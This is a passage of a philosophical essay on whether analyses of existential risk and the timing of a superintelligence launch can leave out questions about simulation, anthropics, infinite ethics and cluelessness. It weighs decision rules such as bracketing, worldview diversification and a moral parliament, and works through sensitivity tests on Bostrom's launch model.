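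That willingness could fund refuges, which would help few people alive today but might allow survivors to rebuild. An average of $5 a year from each American would provide up to $1.65 billion annually. Shulman and Thornley believe longtermists could raise the amount by persuading people, and cite a survey on attitudes to extinction. In it, 23 per cent of respondents judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills almost everyone. The share rose to 50 per cent when people were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they were also asked to suppose that life would be much better in the future.

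Familiar reasons may be sufficient for one conclusion but not for the next. They can show that a government should spend more than it does now without showing when it should stop. Shulman and Thornley reply that spending beyond what a cost-benefit test supports would achieve little, because the most effective measures pass the test and measures often overlap. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Halving either chance reduces the total risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other reduces it by only another quarter of a point.

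Shulman and Thornley conclude that their policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. A longtermist who expects a vast future could accept this and still care a great deal about the remaining difference in risk. They reply on political grounds that longtermists have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences, and that people who fear longtermists will go too far may shut them out, leaving both present and future generations worse off.

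Arcane considerations could still affect the size of the gap by changing estimates of the number of future lives or the value of saving them. They are much less likely to undermine the case for prototype vaccines, which is based only on benefits to people alive today. The question of when to launch superintelligence is different because the familiar reasons conflict and no option is clearly good enough.

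### When we can't tell which way an effect points

Someone might also leave out arcane considerations because she can't tell whether they count for or against a policy. She would argue that since these considerations give no guidance and other effects do, we should act on the effects we can assess. Whether she is right depends on why we can't tell which way the arcane considerations count.

Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about the consequences of our acts. One kind arises even when you help an old lady across the road. You both run slightly late for the rest of the day and delay other people by a few seconds, and as a result some of them conceive different children. What those children and their descendants do will matter far more than the help did. These effects do not fade with time, and they are unlikely to cancel out. Similarly, if you repeatedly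 toss a coin and step forwards on heads and backwards on tails, your typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of tosses. So you have almost no idea whether helping her will make the world better in the end.

You can still know that helping has the higher expected value. Helping could lead to an extra dictator in the twenty-second century, but it is equally plausible that walking past would. These possibilities cancel exactly in the calculation, even though the actual effects won't. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

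James Lenman, a philosopher, objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which tells us to give possibilities equal probability when no evidence favours any of them. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. Suppose you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf. The chance that it is red seems to be one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but much lower if you list all the colours. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but she thinks we need some version of it, since even the statistics of medical trials depend on one.

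Complex cluelessness arises when we have reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, at least for a time, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be harmful and that it would be beneficial. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments are not symmetric, so we can't assume that the harms and benefits cancel. The net effect of the change in population may be larger than the benefit to the children.

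Most arcane considerations seem to be of this complex kind. A simulator who wants entertainment would give us different reasons to act than one who wants an accurate record of history, and those reasons may not cancel out. But some arcane considerations have a fairly clear direction. For example, if short-lived simulations contain many copies of us, long-term projects lose some of their advantage over short-term help, and the argument from cluelessness doesn't justify leaving that out.

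Greaves explores the idea that people in such situations should have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. They are clueless when one option is better on some probabilities in the range and the other is better on the rest. She considers a permissive rule that makes both options acceptable in that case.

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) think we can do better. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, they use "bracketing" to mean a decision rule: we disregard the people for whom we can't tell which option is better, and choose what is best for the others. The rule can also be applied to regions of space and time instead of people, which helps with distant futures where we can't identify individuals.

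They illustrate this with a choice between a malaria charity and one that grants wishes to critically ill children. The numbers are invented.

| | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future, if resources run out | Future, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Malaria charity** | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| **Wish charity** | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

The chance that resources run out is 30 per cent if you give to the wish charity, and somewhere between 30 and 80 per cent if you give to the malaria charity. The wish charity has an expected value of 6, while the malaria charity's is anywhere from −60 to 15, so neither is clearly better. Bracketing removes the future from the comparison, which leaves 10 for the malaria charity and 1 for the wish charity.

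The simplest version of the rule, which Kollin and colleagues call bottom-up bracketing, removes people one at a time. It can choose an option that is certain to produce less welfare. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 unit of welfare and gives 10 units to either Ben or Carl, while option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 units to whichever man A would leave out. Because you have no idea which man that is, you can't tell which option is better for Ben or for Carl. The rule therefore removes both men and chooses A because it is better for Ann, even though B produces 20 units in total and A only 11, whichever man A benefits.

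Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing, which is based on the largest groups for whom one option is clearly better. Here that group is all three people, so the rule selects B. An essay by Impartial Partially (August 2026), in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, also compares the two versions.

Both versions can rank options in a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because each comparison may leave out different people. Someone who followed such a ranking step by step might trade what she has for something strictly worse. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by first excluding any plan that involves a clearly worse choice, then applying bracketing to the plans that remain.

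A more basic objection is that an effect isn't zero just because we don't know whether it's good or bad. The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a similar point about related principles. When two options are exactly balanced for one person, a small benefit to somebody else can decide between them. But when we merely can't compare the options for that person, he writes, "there was no tie to be broken". Kollin and colleagues call the objection question-begging, because on their view an effect whose direction we can't determine provides no reason either way. They add that bracketing may tell us what to choose without telling us which outcome is better.

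Their reply works as a defence of choosing the malaria charity when you have to choose today, but it doesn't justify reporting that the expected effect on the future is zero. This matters when research could reveal whether the effect is good or bad, because a large effect may then be well worth investigating, whereas a zero effect is not. Kollin and colleagues admit that their rule may not always support gathering information, even when it seems necessary.

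Bracketing also removes many considerations that are not arcane. Its proponents argue that it favours helping people in the near future, because we are generally clueless about what would be best for distant generations. For example, reducing nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone cause one. Greaves and MacAskill, in their defence of strong longtermism, doubt that our uncertainty is so severe. They think no reasonable range of probabilities includes any that imply that work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident.

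DiGiovanni, one of them, has argued separately that we can't say which actions better serve the good of everyone. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, a 2026 contest notice, says his case has received little public response and no definitive critique. An analyst who ignores simulators because their effect is unclear should therefore ask whether she can predict how a mundane policy will affect people in a thousand years. If she can't, then by the same reasoning she should leave those people out of her analysis too.

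### Governments, foundations and scholars

Public justification matters most for a government, which taxes and coerces people who disagree with it. The sufficiency reason also suits a government, because officials already know how to apply a cost-benefit test. Officials can divide the labour by commissioning separate studies, but a minister who must approve or ban a technology takes responsibility for all its effects, including those no study covered.

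A foundation that spends private money doesn't need to convince a majority. It can fund refuges or research into anthropic reasoning based on arguments that few voters accept, and the commitment that Shulman and Thornley recommend applies only to politics. Sufficiency is less useful to a foundation, because it has to choose among many projects whose benefits exceed their costs, and arcane considerations could change which of them comes first. A foundation's position is closer to a government's if its projects impose serious risks on the public, since the people at risk can reasonably ask for reasons they could accept.

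Dividing the labour is easiest to justify for scholars, who can publish a conditional result without acting on it. Public reason doesn't restrict what they may study. Because they don't have to choose a policy today, bracketing gives them no reason to ignore an effect whose direction is unclear. If the effect could be large, that uncertainty is a reason to study it.

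## Risks of setting arcane questions aside

A study that leaves out arcane questions can mislead people even if everything in it is correct. The answer to one of the omitted questions might reverse the recommendation. The analyst may also have no good reason for stopping where she did. A government may have to act before anyone returns to the omitted questions, if anyone ever does.

### When an omitted question reverses the answer

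An analyst who hasn't looked at a question can't know whether the answer would change her ranking of the options. The case for strong longtermism shows how much can depend on the answer. In Carlsmith's reconstruction, its empirical premise is that we can expect to improve the lives of a very large but finite number of future people. Its moral premise is that, because of this, the long-term future should be the focus of our moral attention.

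His thesis argues that anthropic reasoning, simulation arguments and infinite ethics can disrupt the most straightforward version of the case for longtermism. Anthropic reasoning and simulation arguments threaten its empirical premise, which is usually that we live very early in the history of a civilisation that will one day fill the reachable universe. Infinite ethics threatens its moral premise, because it raises problems for the views about population that most naturally support longtermism and shifts attention from astronomical effects to infinite ones.

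An arcane question can change the estimates enormously without changing the order of the options, as simulated copies do on Tomasik's figures. Those figures don't show that longtermism is false. Tomasik concludes that the choice between short-term and far-future work remains open and deserves more research, which seems right because his inputs are guesses and other guesses reverse the ranking.

One reply is that nobody can consider everything. In 80,000 Hours' *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion*, a 2023 interview, Carlsmith compares ignoring a question to staying at home on election day. The issue doesn't go away, but you lose your influence over it. He thinks this is often acceptable. That is sensible for a private person, but an analyst is more like someone who publishes a voting guide and leaves out a contest, because her readers may also lose their influence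 without noticing.

Carlsmith also gives a reason to distrust some reversals. If a philosophy implies that nuclear war wouldn't matter, he thinks the philosophy is probably at fault. He adds that discovering a larger problem doesn't make a smaller one less serious. Preventing the Second World War might have been more important than saving one dying person, but that person's whole life was still at stake. An arcane argument that something matters even more than a familiar disaster is therefore easier to believe than an arcane argument that the disaster doesn't matter at all.

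### The train to crazy town

In Wiblin and Harris's podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021), Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy compares following philosophical arguments to riding a "train to crazy town". Some altruists get off before the stop where the vast number of possible future lives makes existential risk the only thing worth working on. Longtermists stay on until that stop, but there may be more stops after it. According to Carlsmith, Cotra said that anthropics, simulations and infinite ethics were part of why she questioned whether longtermism should be the sole priority of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and act on the best ways of doing good.

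It is hard to explain why anyone should follow a line of reasoning to one strange conclusion but not to the next. Effective altruists generally accept that a 1 per cent chance of saving a thousand lives is better than saving one life for certain, although many people would find this offensive. Having accepted that, they can't reject the next conclusion merely because it is strange. Carlsmith suggests that longtermism, which critics call too weird, is "not weird enough" by the standards of the reasoning that led to it. If we follow that reasoning further, the theories sometimes give no answer at all, and he says that we then "run out of track".

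Bostrom's boundary between the mundane and the arcane has the same weakness. It depends on how readers react, and a reader who has accepted lives of 1,400 years has already gone far beyond ordinary assumptions.

Peter McLaughlin doubts that anyone can get off the train. In *The train to crazy town* (2022), he suggests that the later stops require no premises beyond those that got you on board. He relies on a 1996 article by the economist Tyler Cowen about moral theories that can compare any two options and that give some weight to welfare. Suppose option A is better than option B in every respect except perhaps welfare, and we keep adding welfare to B while changing nothing else. Either enough welfare eventually makes B better, outweighing rights, family ties and everything else, or each extra unit counts for so much less than the one before that B never catches up.

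Suppose that A's other advantages are worth 100 points. If every happy life added to B is worth one point, B is better from the 101st life onwards. If the first life is worth 50 points and each later life is worth half as much as the one before, B never reaches 100. But the 20th life is then worth less than a ten-thousandth of a point. Another billion lives would add almost nothing, which people who care about the future because it is so vast can't accept.

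When Cowen raised some of these points with William MacAskill, MacAskill answered that we should divide our confidence among several moral theories and look for a compromise. McLaughlin replies that the usual methods for finding one also put every option on a single scale, so the theory with the largest stakes dominates again. He prefers to give up the assumption that we can always compare two options. We would then have to weigh some values case by case, using judgement. He is more than 60 per cent confident that something like this is right. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's point that we can have good reason to draw a line somewhere without good reason to draw it in any particular place.

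This helps an analyst who has to stop somewhere, but it doesn't show that the best place to stop is where readers start to feel uneasy. It also concerns only values. Refusing to put all values on one scale doesn't make it less likely that we live in a simulation, or settle what we should infer from our place in the order of human births.

Carlsmith considers the train metaphor misleading, because there is no single line with a fixed order of stops and people who reject longtermism still face many of the same problems. He prefers to speak of a wilderness with many paths. He also points out that you can find an idea worth studying without changing your life because of it, whereas a passenger is either on the train or off it. An analyst can likewise give arguments different weights instead of looking for one place to stop.

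### Free inquiry and restrained action

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed a different answer in a June 2026 post, also called *The train to crazy town*. He wants people to follow arguments wherever they lead and to feel free not to act on the conclusions. He finds that his students' reasoning is most obviously biased on topics like eating meat and giving to charity, because they feel they have to defend what they already do. He thinks people would make more moral progress if they could admit they fall short.

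Chappell then places two restraints on action. He would divide resources among worldviews roughly in proportion to their credibility, to stop one theory from taking over. Suppose you have 2 per cent confidence in a view on which one cause matters a billion times more than anything else. Maximising expected value across all views would give that cause nearly all your money, at least until further spending on it achieved much less. Chappell's rule would give the view about 2 per cent. He admits that the allocation is partly arbitrary and that deciding which views deserve a share takes judgement.

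The other restraint is to obey common-sense rules against acts such as theft and violence, even when a calculation favours breaking them. Such calculations more often come from motivated reasoning or other mistakes than from an accurate view of the consequences, and people can't tell when they are making these mistakes. Chappell allows common-sense exceptions, such as lying to a murderer who asks where his victim is.

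Combining free inquiry with restraint in action works better for a person or a foundation than for a policy analyst. A private thinker can believe something and do nothing about it, but analysts write so that other people will act. Bostrom wrote that his timing analysis did not by itself support any policy, but some readers still took it as advice. Analysts can't ensure that a minister will show the restraint they would. If they hide their arcane conclusions for that reason, their inquiry is no longer free in the way Chappell wants.

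Both restraints, dividing resources among worldviews and following common sense, also fit some decisions badly. A government can divide a research budget this way, but it can't launch part of a superintelligence. Common sense clearly forbids assassination, but it has no settled rule about how long to wait before launching such a system.

A commenter on Chappell's post noted that Descartes also kept his conduct fixed while he questioned what he could know, and thought that people must eventually resolve the tension between what they believe and what they do. An analyst reaches that point when she has to recommend something. Chappell's distinction can still help her before then, because she can investigate an arcane argument and report what it implies without basing her recommendation on it.

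### Decisions that don't stay open

Postponing a question works only while the decision that depends on it stays open. Carlsmith would leave most arcane questions to future people, who may be wiser than we are. He calls this approach "wisdom longtermism", which aims for a wise and capable civilisation, whereas "welfare longtermism" focuses on the welfare of the finite number of people who may live in the future. When urged to act on an arcane argument now, he asks whether that seems better than leaving it to future people. Acting now may well be better if the decision will no longer be open to them.

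MacAskill worries about value lock-in, the point after which a society's values become very hard to change. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes his advice to make as much moral progress as possible before any such point. Ideally, humanity would first have a "long reflection", a stable and safe period in which people work out what a better society would be. He thinks this would be worth many centuries before we lock in values or spread across the stars. Until then, he thinks we should keep our options open and prevent smaller lock-ins too.

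Advanced AI could lead to a lock-in that nobody intended. A system that makes important decisions must have some way of choosing under uncertainty, and that may amount to an answer to an arcane question:

- If it follows causal decision theory, evidence that distant civilisations would cooperate along with it gives it no reason to cooperate with them.
- If it uses the self-sampling assumption, it may expect a much smaller future for humanity than if it uses self-indication.
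- If it gives no weight to the interests of software, it may run large numbers of suffering programs.

A developer who never considers these questions will still build a system that behaves in one way or another. One response is Oesterheld's proposal to ensure that future AI systems reason well about decision theory.

A capable system might notice and correct a bad assumption, but it would have to judge the correction using the methods it already had, so some errors could survive. Others might come to light only after the system had made binding commitments or settled distant galaxies. Keeping the system open to change by people would allow more time to correct errors, but this would help only if people used that time to examine the assumptions.

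Leaving questions to future people also carries some risk. Carlsmith accepts that they might discover too late that we should have acted differently. He also warns against assuming that a civilisation will become wise just because it survives. His approach still seems right for most of infinite ethics, since we can try to prevent a pandemic without knowing how to rank infinite worlds. It is less suitable for the assumptions we build into powerful AI systems, because future people may inherit the effects of those assumptions as well as the unanswered question.

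Bostrom's timing paper is a difficult case for setting arcane questions aside, because the launch it analyses might be irreversible. Häggström objects that a misaligned superintelligence could arrive before the promised study of impersonal considerations, and the same objection applies equally to a study of arcane ones. Bostrom's models usually recommend a pause of between a few months and a few years, which is little time for questions that philosophers have debated for decades.

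### Studies that nobody writes

Even if the decision stays open, somebody has to return to the question. Bostrom has said that his impersonal study may never appear, and he has promised even less about an arcane one. He also thinks that analysing every aspect of our situation may be infeasible. Few people are better placed to add the arcane questions to his model, since he has written on several of them, and it is unclear who would do it if he doesn't.

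Indirect evidence suggests that few people work on arcane questions. Carlsmith wrote a thesis of about 67,000 words on three of them, but he says that most of his work has been on other subjects. His best guess is that "it's worth having a few people" think more about these questions now, partly to check whether any of them can't wait. The Center on Long-Term Risk has published on evidential cooperation but doesn't currently treat it as a research priority.

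The questions also get less attention in public than in private. Carlsmith says in his thesis that, in his experience, philosophically minded effective altruists take these objections to longtermism more seriously than most others. But the objections don't feature prominently in well-known books on the long-term future by Toby Ord and MacAskill. This could be due to embarrassment or to the difficulty of explaining infinite ethics to a general audience.

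The label "arcane" may also put researchers off. Carlsmith dislikes the word "crazy" in Cotra's metaphor because it is pejorative and suggests that you must either dismiss the ideas or go crazy yourself. "Arcane" is milder, but a young philosopher might still hesitate to specialise in a subject whose name suggests that most people find it odd. Carlsmith has also noticed that otherwise rigorous people lower their standards when discussing simulations. If careful researchers avoid a subject and others treat it as a game, the resulting work will be poor, which will then seem to justify avoiding the subject.

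But strangeness also attracts people. Carlsmith calls these topics "intellectual catnip" and worries that they distract people from more practical work. The label can also help readers. By listing the considerations he calls arcane, Bostrom shows readers what his paper leaves out, which they would not learn if he had omitted them silently. It is therefore hard to say whether the word "arcane" does more harm than good.

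Chappell warns against both dismissing unusual causes outright and following abstract arguments blindly. Ignoring a view that implies enormous stakes is reasonable only if the evidence justifies overwhelming confidence that the view is false. He wants society to give speculative causes some, but not all, of its resources. A few researchers may be enough for questions that can wait for centuries. The case for adding researchers is stronger for questions that the design of AI systems could soon settle.

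### The opposite mistake

Acting on a mistaken exotic argument can be worse than ignoring a sound one. According to a description quoted in Eevee's forum announcement of the Cotra interview (2021), Open Philanthropy wants to take big ideas seriously without "going all in on philosophical arguments" that may turn out to be completely wrong.

As a warning, Chappell mentions a prominent longtermist who later went to prison after gambling with his customers' deposits. The man had said he would accept a 49 per cent chance of destroying the world for a 51 per cent chance of doubling it and all its value. Each such gamble raises the expected value by 2 per cent, but after ten of them the chance that the world still exists is only about 1 in 840.

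Some people protect themselves by distrusting clever arguments in general. The blogger Scott Alexander found conspiracy theories convincing, and then the rebuttals, so he decided to trust the experts. He calls this "epistemic learned helplessness". Carlsmith thinks it is reasonable for people who know that anyone clever can persuade them of anything, though experts can be wrong too. Carlsmith himself treats a strange argument as merely interesting until he has studied it closely enough that he would probably have found any obvious flaw. He has now studied the simulation argument that closely, but he still doesn't know what we should do about it.

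Which mistake is worse depends on the action the argument supports. A foundation that funds a study because of a weak argument about simulations loses a little money, but a government that gives up on preventing extinction because of a weak version of the doomsday argument could put everyone's lives at risk. Chappell is open to speculative reasoning that expands our options and protects us against more kinds of disaster, but thinks speculation that narrows our options or leaves us more exposed should stay in academic discussion. Analysts should likewise require much stronger support before acting on an arcane argument than before studying it.

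Setting arcane questions aside is easiest to justify when the ordinary recommendation is a safe default. A vaccine stockpile will help people in the next pandemic even if the analyst was wrong to ignore the simulation hypothesis, and a later government can change the policy. The decision whether to launch a superintelligence has no safe default, because building it could be irreversible, and so could delaying it if Bostrom is right that a pause might become permanent. An analyst who leaves arcane questions out of that decision may be taking the same kind of risk as someone who acts on a bad answer to them.

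## Testing whether a conclusion survives the arcane questions

An analyst can often find out how much an arcane question matters without answering it, by adding it to her model, trying different answers and seeing whether the recommendation changes. Bostrom's simplest model, which compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, is a good test case. In the model, people live another 40 years on average without a launch and 1,400 after a successful one, so launching raises life expectancy if the risk that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. Bostrom didn't test this threshold against arcane questions. The test requires some made-up inputs, which are not estimates and only illustrate how the threshold behaves.

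### Three ways into the model

Some arcane questions change a parameter. Let k be the probability that launching superintelligence would make simulators switch our world off, and suppose that never launching carries no such risk. If x is the risk that the launch itself kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x)(1 − k) × 1,400 > 40.

The threshold for x is therefore 1 − 40/[1,400(1 − k)].

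| Probability that launching triggers a shutdown (k) | Risk below which launching raises life expectancy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97 per cent |
| 0.2 | 96 per cent |
| 0.5 | 94 per cent |
| 0.9 | 71 per cent |
| 0.97 | about 5 per cent |

The threshold hardly changes until k is very high, and then it falls sharply. But k can't be higher than the probability that we are simulated, which Bostrom put at around 20 per cent in 2008. For someone who agrees with that figure, the threshold would still be 96 per cent even if she were certain that every simulation ends at launch, so she doesn't need to know what simulators want.

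This result depends on the danger coming all at once. In the worked case of Bostrom's timing model, a one-off shutdown risk of 50 per cent would raise the best delay only from 9.4 to 9.7 years. A 2 per cent annual risk that begins with the launch would raise it to about 26 years. If we were certain to face that annual risk, people could expect only about 48 more years after a successful launch, and the threshold would be about one in six. An analyst who tested only the one-off risk would wrongly conclude that simulations don't matter here.

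Other arcane questions add a term. Suppose a failed launch would also harm beings outside humanity who already exist, such as an alien civilisation that our misaligned superintelligence goes on to attack. If the harm is equivalent to losing H years of life for every living human, launching is worthwhile when

(1 − x) × 1,400 − xH > 40.

With H at 1,400, the threshold falls to about 49 per cent. At 14,000 it is about 9 per cent, and at 140,000 about 1 per cent. Because the size of a harm has no upper limit, a large enough harm can push the threshold as close to zero as you like. Benefits have much less effect. If a successful launch also helped outsiders by the equivalent of 1,400 years per living human, the threshold would rise only to 99 per cent, because it was already close to the maximum of 100 per cent. In this model, overlooking a harm to outsiders is therefore a much worse mistake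 than overlooking a benefit.

Testing one question at a time can also mislead. Suppose some anthropic argument cut expected life after a successful launch from 1,400 years to 140. That alone would lower the threshold to 71 per cent, and harm to outsiders alone, with H at 1,400, would lower it to 49 per cent. Together they would lower it to about 6 per cent.

Finally, some answers to the arcane questions would make the comparison impossible. If expected lifespans are infinite both with and without a launch, as Bostrom's footnote allows, the model has no threshold to test.

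An analyst could restore a threshold by changing the rule for comparing lifespans. If the chance of infinite life is the same whether or not we launch, she can ignore it and count only the finite difference, which gives 97 per cent again. But if a successful launch offers even a one in a billion chance of infinite life that we would otherwise lack, launching is better at any risk below 100 per cent. The answer depends on which rule she adopts and on differences in probability that nobody could measure. Sensitivity tests help when an arcane question changes a parameter or adds a term, but not in this case.

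One topic can affect the model in all three ways, so it is better to sort individual claims than whole topics. The simulation hypothesis, for example, changes a parameter if launching might trigger a shutdown, adds a term if our simulated copies count separately, and prevents the comparison if simulators might bring the dead back to live forever.

When a test shows that the recommendation depends on an open question, or when no test is possible, somebody still has to decide. There are at least four ways to act in the meantime.

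### Directions that many values share

One way is to look for changes that people with very different values would all have reason to make. Bostrom and colleagues call this a "vector field" approach in their chapter on public policy and superintelligence. A vector field assigns an arrow to every point in a space, as a wind map does. Here each point is a moral or political position, and its arrow shows how the arrival of superintelligence should change the policies that someone in that position prefers.

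Their example is economic equality. Suppose you think states should give it a certain emphasis, X, under present circumstances. The arrival of superintelligence would create special circumstances in which you should want states to give it the emphasis f(X) instead. The function f might add a fixed amount, in which case a socialist and a libertarian would both want more emphasis on equality but still disagree about how much is right. Or f might be more complicated, because some kinds of inequality could stop mattering and others could become more important.

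This avoids the need to defend one moral theory or work through a list of them one by one. Bostrom and colleagues exclude any shared direction that would be bad for everyone. For example, if superintelligence gave each of two rivals more reason to harm the other, the shared direction would be to "put greater emphasis on attacking each other", which neither would want as a general policy.

The same method works for different answers to arcane questions. The threshold in the launch model varies greatly with k and H, but a lower risk of catastrophe is better for any k below 1 and any harm to outsiders. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth 14 years of life per person if we ignore both questions, 28 years if H is 1,400, and 1.4 years if k is 0.9. A developer that can easily make its system safer therefore has reason to do so without first settling whether aliens or simulators exist.

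The main weakness is that agreement on a direction doesn't settle how far to go, and some choices have no shared direction. If making superintelligence safer takes time, people will die in the meantime, and the analyst has to weigh their deaths against the lower risk. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who care a lot about their own long-term survival may want superintelligence soon, whereas people who care little about distant years of their own lives might prefer to postpone it until they are close to death.

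Arcane questions make the disagreement about speed worse. The risk that simulators will end our world at launch is a reason to wait, but the cosmic host that Bostrom describes might dislike delays that could become permanent. Bostrom and colleagues accept that if superintelligence had entirely different implications for every ideology, f would be only a lookup table. Analysts would then have to pick one standard or examine each separately, which the method was supposed to avoid.

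### Dividing resources among worldviews

A funder can also support several views at once. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why the grant-maker he co-founded, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), does this. By a worldview he means a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. The beliefs may concern facts, values or methods, which are often hard to separate.

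Karnofsky compares a malaria charity with campaigns to free hens from cages. He estimates that the charity can save a year of human life for about $100, and that the campaigns can significantly improve a year of a hen's life for about one cent. If a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a human's, the campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If hens don't matter at all, the campaigns do no good. The right value for a hen is very unlikely to make the two equally good, so it can seem best to guess and put all the money into one of them.

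His main reply is that returns diminish. Suppose one of ten worldviews offers opportunities five times as good as each of the others, and spending ten times as much on any worldview does only twice as much good. Let one unit be the good that a tenth of the budget does when spent on one of the other nine. Spending everything on the best worldview then does 10 units of good. Dividing the budget equally does 14, because the best worldview contributes 5 and the other nine contribute 1 each.

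On these assumptions, concentrating the money becomes better once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others. Arcane arguments usually imply much larger differences. On Tomasik's figures, for example, far-future work is 10 million times as valuable as short-term help. Karnofsky accepts that this argument for diversifying probably fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude, but he doubts that the plausible ones differ that much, given how uncertain he is about the whole method of estimating their value.

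He has another argument that doesn't require the worldviews to be similarly valuable. People with conflicting values who don't yet know which of them will become rich might agree that whoever does should put some money into the causes that matter most to the others. With the same diminishing returns, the rich person would achieve about half as much as she could have by her own standards, but far more by everyone else's.

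In a 2018 update, Open Philanthropy proposed dividing its money into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. It argued that a single standard could beg the question. For example, some people distrust speculative estimates about the distant future, and an expected-value calculation that relies on such estimates can't fairly settle whether their distrust is justified.

The choice of unit causes a similar problem, because it can change the answer even when the probabilities stay the same. Suppose you are unsure whether a chicken matters at least 1 per cent as much as a human or not at all. If you measure value in human lives, even a 10 per cent chance that chickens matter gives them considerable weight, because there are so many of them. If you measure it in chicken lives, the possibility that chickens don't matter makes one human worth an enormous number of units, so humans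 dominate the calculation.

One proposed bucket, for "straightforward charity", would get about 10 per cent of the money. It would fund grants that help people according to fairly simple reasoning, without "highly exotic or speculative claims". This resembles reserving part of the budget for mundane considerations. At least half the money would go to buckets focused on the long-term future.

*Worldview Diversification*, which sets out Coefficient Giving's current policy, lists four worldviews, focused on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals. None of them depends on simulations or infinite value. The organisation generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, and says it has no precise formula.

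Diversifying also means accepting that one will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard". A bigger weakness for arcane questions is that somebody has to decide which worldviews are credible enough to get a share, and a worldview that is left out gets nothing, however much is at stake if it is true. Diversifying also works best for large budgets. Karnofsky doesn't recommend it to someone who gives $100,000 a year, and a launch can't be divided at all.

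### A parliament of theories

Bargaining between moral theories may allow them to share influence over indivisible decisions. In the moral parliament, a model Bostrom (2009) proposed and had developed with Toby Ord, each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely you think it is to be true. The delegates then negotiate and vote on what you should do. Bostrom called the model a metaphor that was probably not exactly right and was "a bit under-determined".

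*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) recommends proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a small party's votes then change the options' chances, so larger parties have a reason to bargain for them.

Suppose one party has 90 per cent of the seats and mainly wants an early launch of superintelligence. The other has 10 per cent and mainly wants to protect software that might be sentient. The large party gains 10 points from an early launch and loses half a point from the protections. The small party gains 10 points from the protections and 2 points from a late launch. If each party simply votes for what it wants, the early launch has a 90 per cent chance of winning and the protections have a 10 per cent chance.

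If the two parties agree to vote for an early launch and the protections, both measures are certain to pass. The large party's expected score rises from 8.95 to 9.5, and the small party's rises from 1.2 to 10. The small party, which holds the arcane view, gets the result it wants on the issue it cares about most, and the majority gives up little. Seats depend only on probability, so a theory doesn't get more of them if it implies that infinite value is at stake.

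Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, considers a version in which each theory gets a share of your resources instead of votes. Spending each share as its theory recommends would give much the same result as worldview diversification, but bargaining between the theories can produce deals that are better by each theory's standards. Plant notes that Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out the technical details of this approach and tentatively concluded that it was inferior to the leading alternative.

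The parliament's main weakness is that its decisions depend on rules nobody knows how to choose. In the example, the protections are certain to pass if the parties can trade votes across the two issues. If each issue comes up separately and promises don't carry over, the protections have only a 10 per cent chance. An analyst could therefore change the result by choosing which issues to put on the same agenda, and the theories don't determine which agenda is correct.

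The model also suits some arcane questions better than others. Theories about the moral status of software can sensibly have seats, but the simulation hypothesis is a claim about the world. Its probability should go into every delegate's calculations, as k does in the launch model, and a party that treated the hypothesis as certain would distort those calculations. Worldviews in Karnofsky's sense are harder to place because they mix facts with values. Open Philanthropy was undecided about how far to treat its worldviews as agents with different goals and how far to treat them as beliefs it could assign probabilities to.

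### Leaving the questions to wiser successors

Carlsmith's "wisdom longtermism" leaves most arcane questions to a wiser civilisation. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes the welfare of future people as a lower bound on what is at stake. If something else turns out to matter more, later generations will be better placed to deal with it.

This approach has the practical advantage of relying on familiar judgements, such as Carlsmith's view that a pandemic that killed everyone would probably be bad for our chances of becoming wiser. He also borrows an image from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. If you are digging a hole by hand and a bulldozer is on its way, your digging may not be worth much. Similarly, if science is about to advance rapidly, it may be best to work now only on the questions that affect decisions we can't postpone.

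In *The Last Stop on the Crazy Train*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by listing strange things that might matter enormously. Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms. If there is a 1 in 10¹⁰ chance that atoms are conscious, and a conscious atom would have 1/10¹⁰ of a human's capacity for welfare, then Earth's atoms matter as much in expectation as 10³⁰ people. If every group of neurons large enough to support consciousness has its own mind, a human brain might contain about 2 to the power of 86 billion minds. If there is an afterlife, its value may be infinite.

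There are many arcane possibilities, and they often support opposite actions, so we can't simply act on one of them. Bentham's Bulldog therefore favours protecting the long-term future and improving the values that will guide it, because people with far better technology will be able to promote whatever turns out to matter most.

Several readers objected to this. Jim Buhler asked how anyone could know that preventing extinction does more good than harm once we count all the atoms or hidden minds in the distant future. Another reader pointed out that on many of these strange views people's existence is bad overall, so a large future would be the worst possible outcome. A third argued that if the reasoning depends on unlikely but astronomical stakes, we should focus on reducing existential risk in the kinds of world where such stakes are possible. That could require very different work from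 reducing the risk in general.

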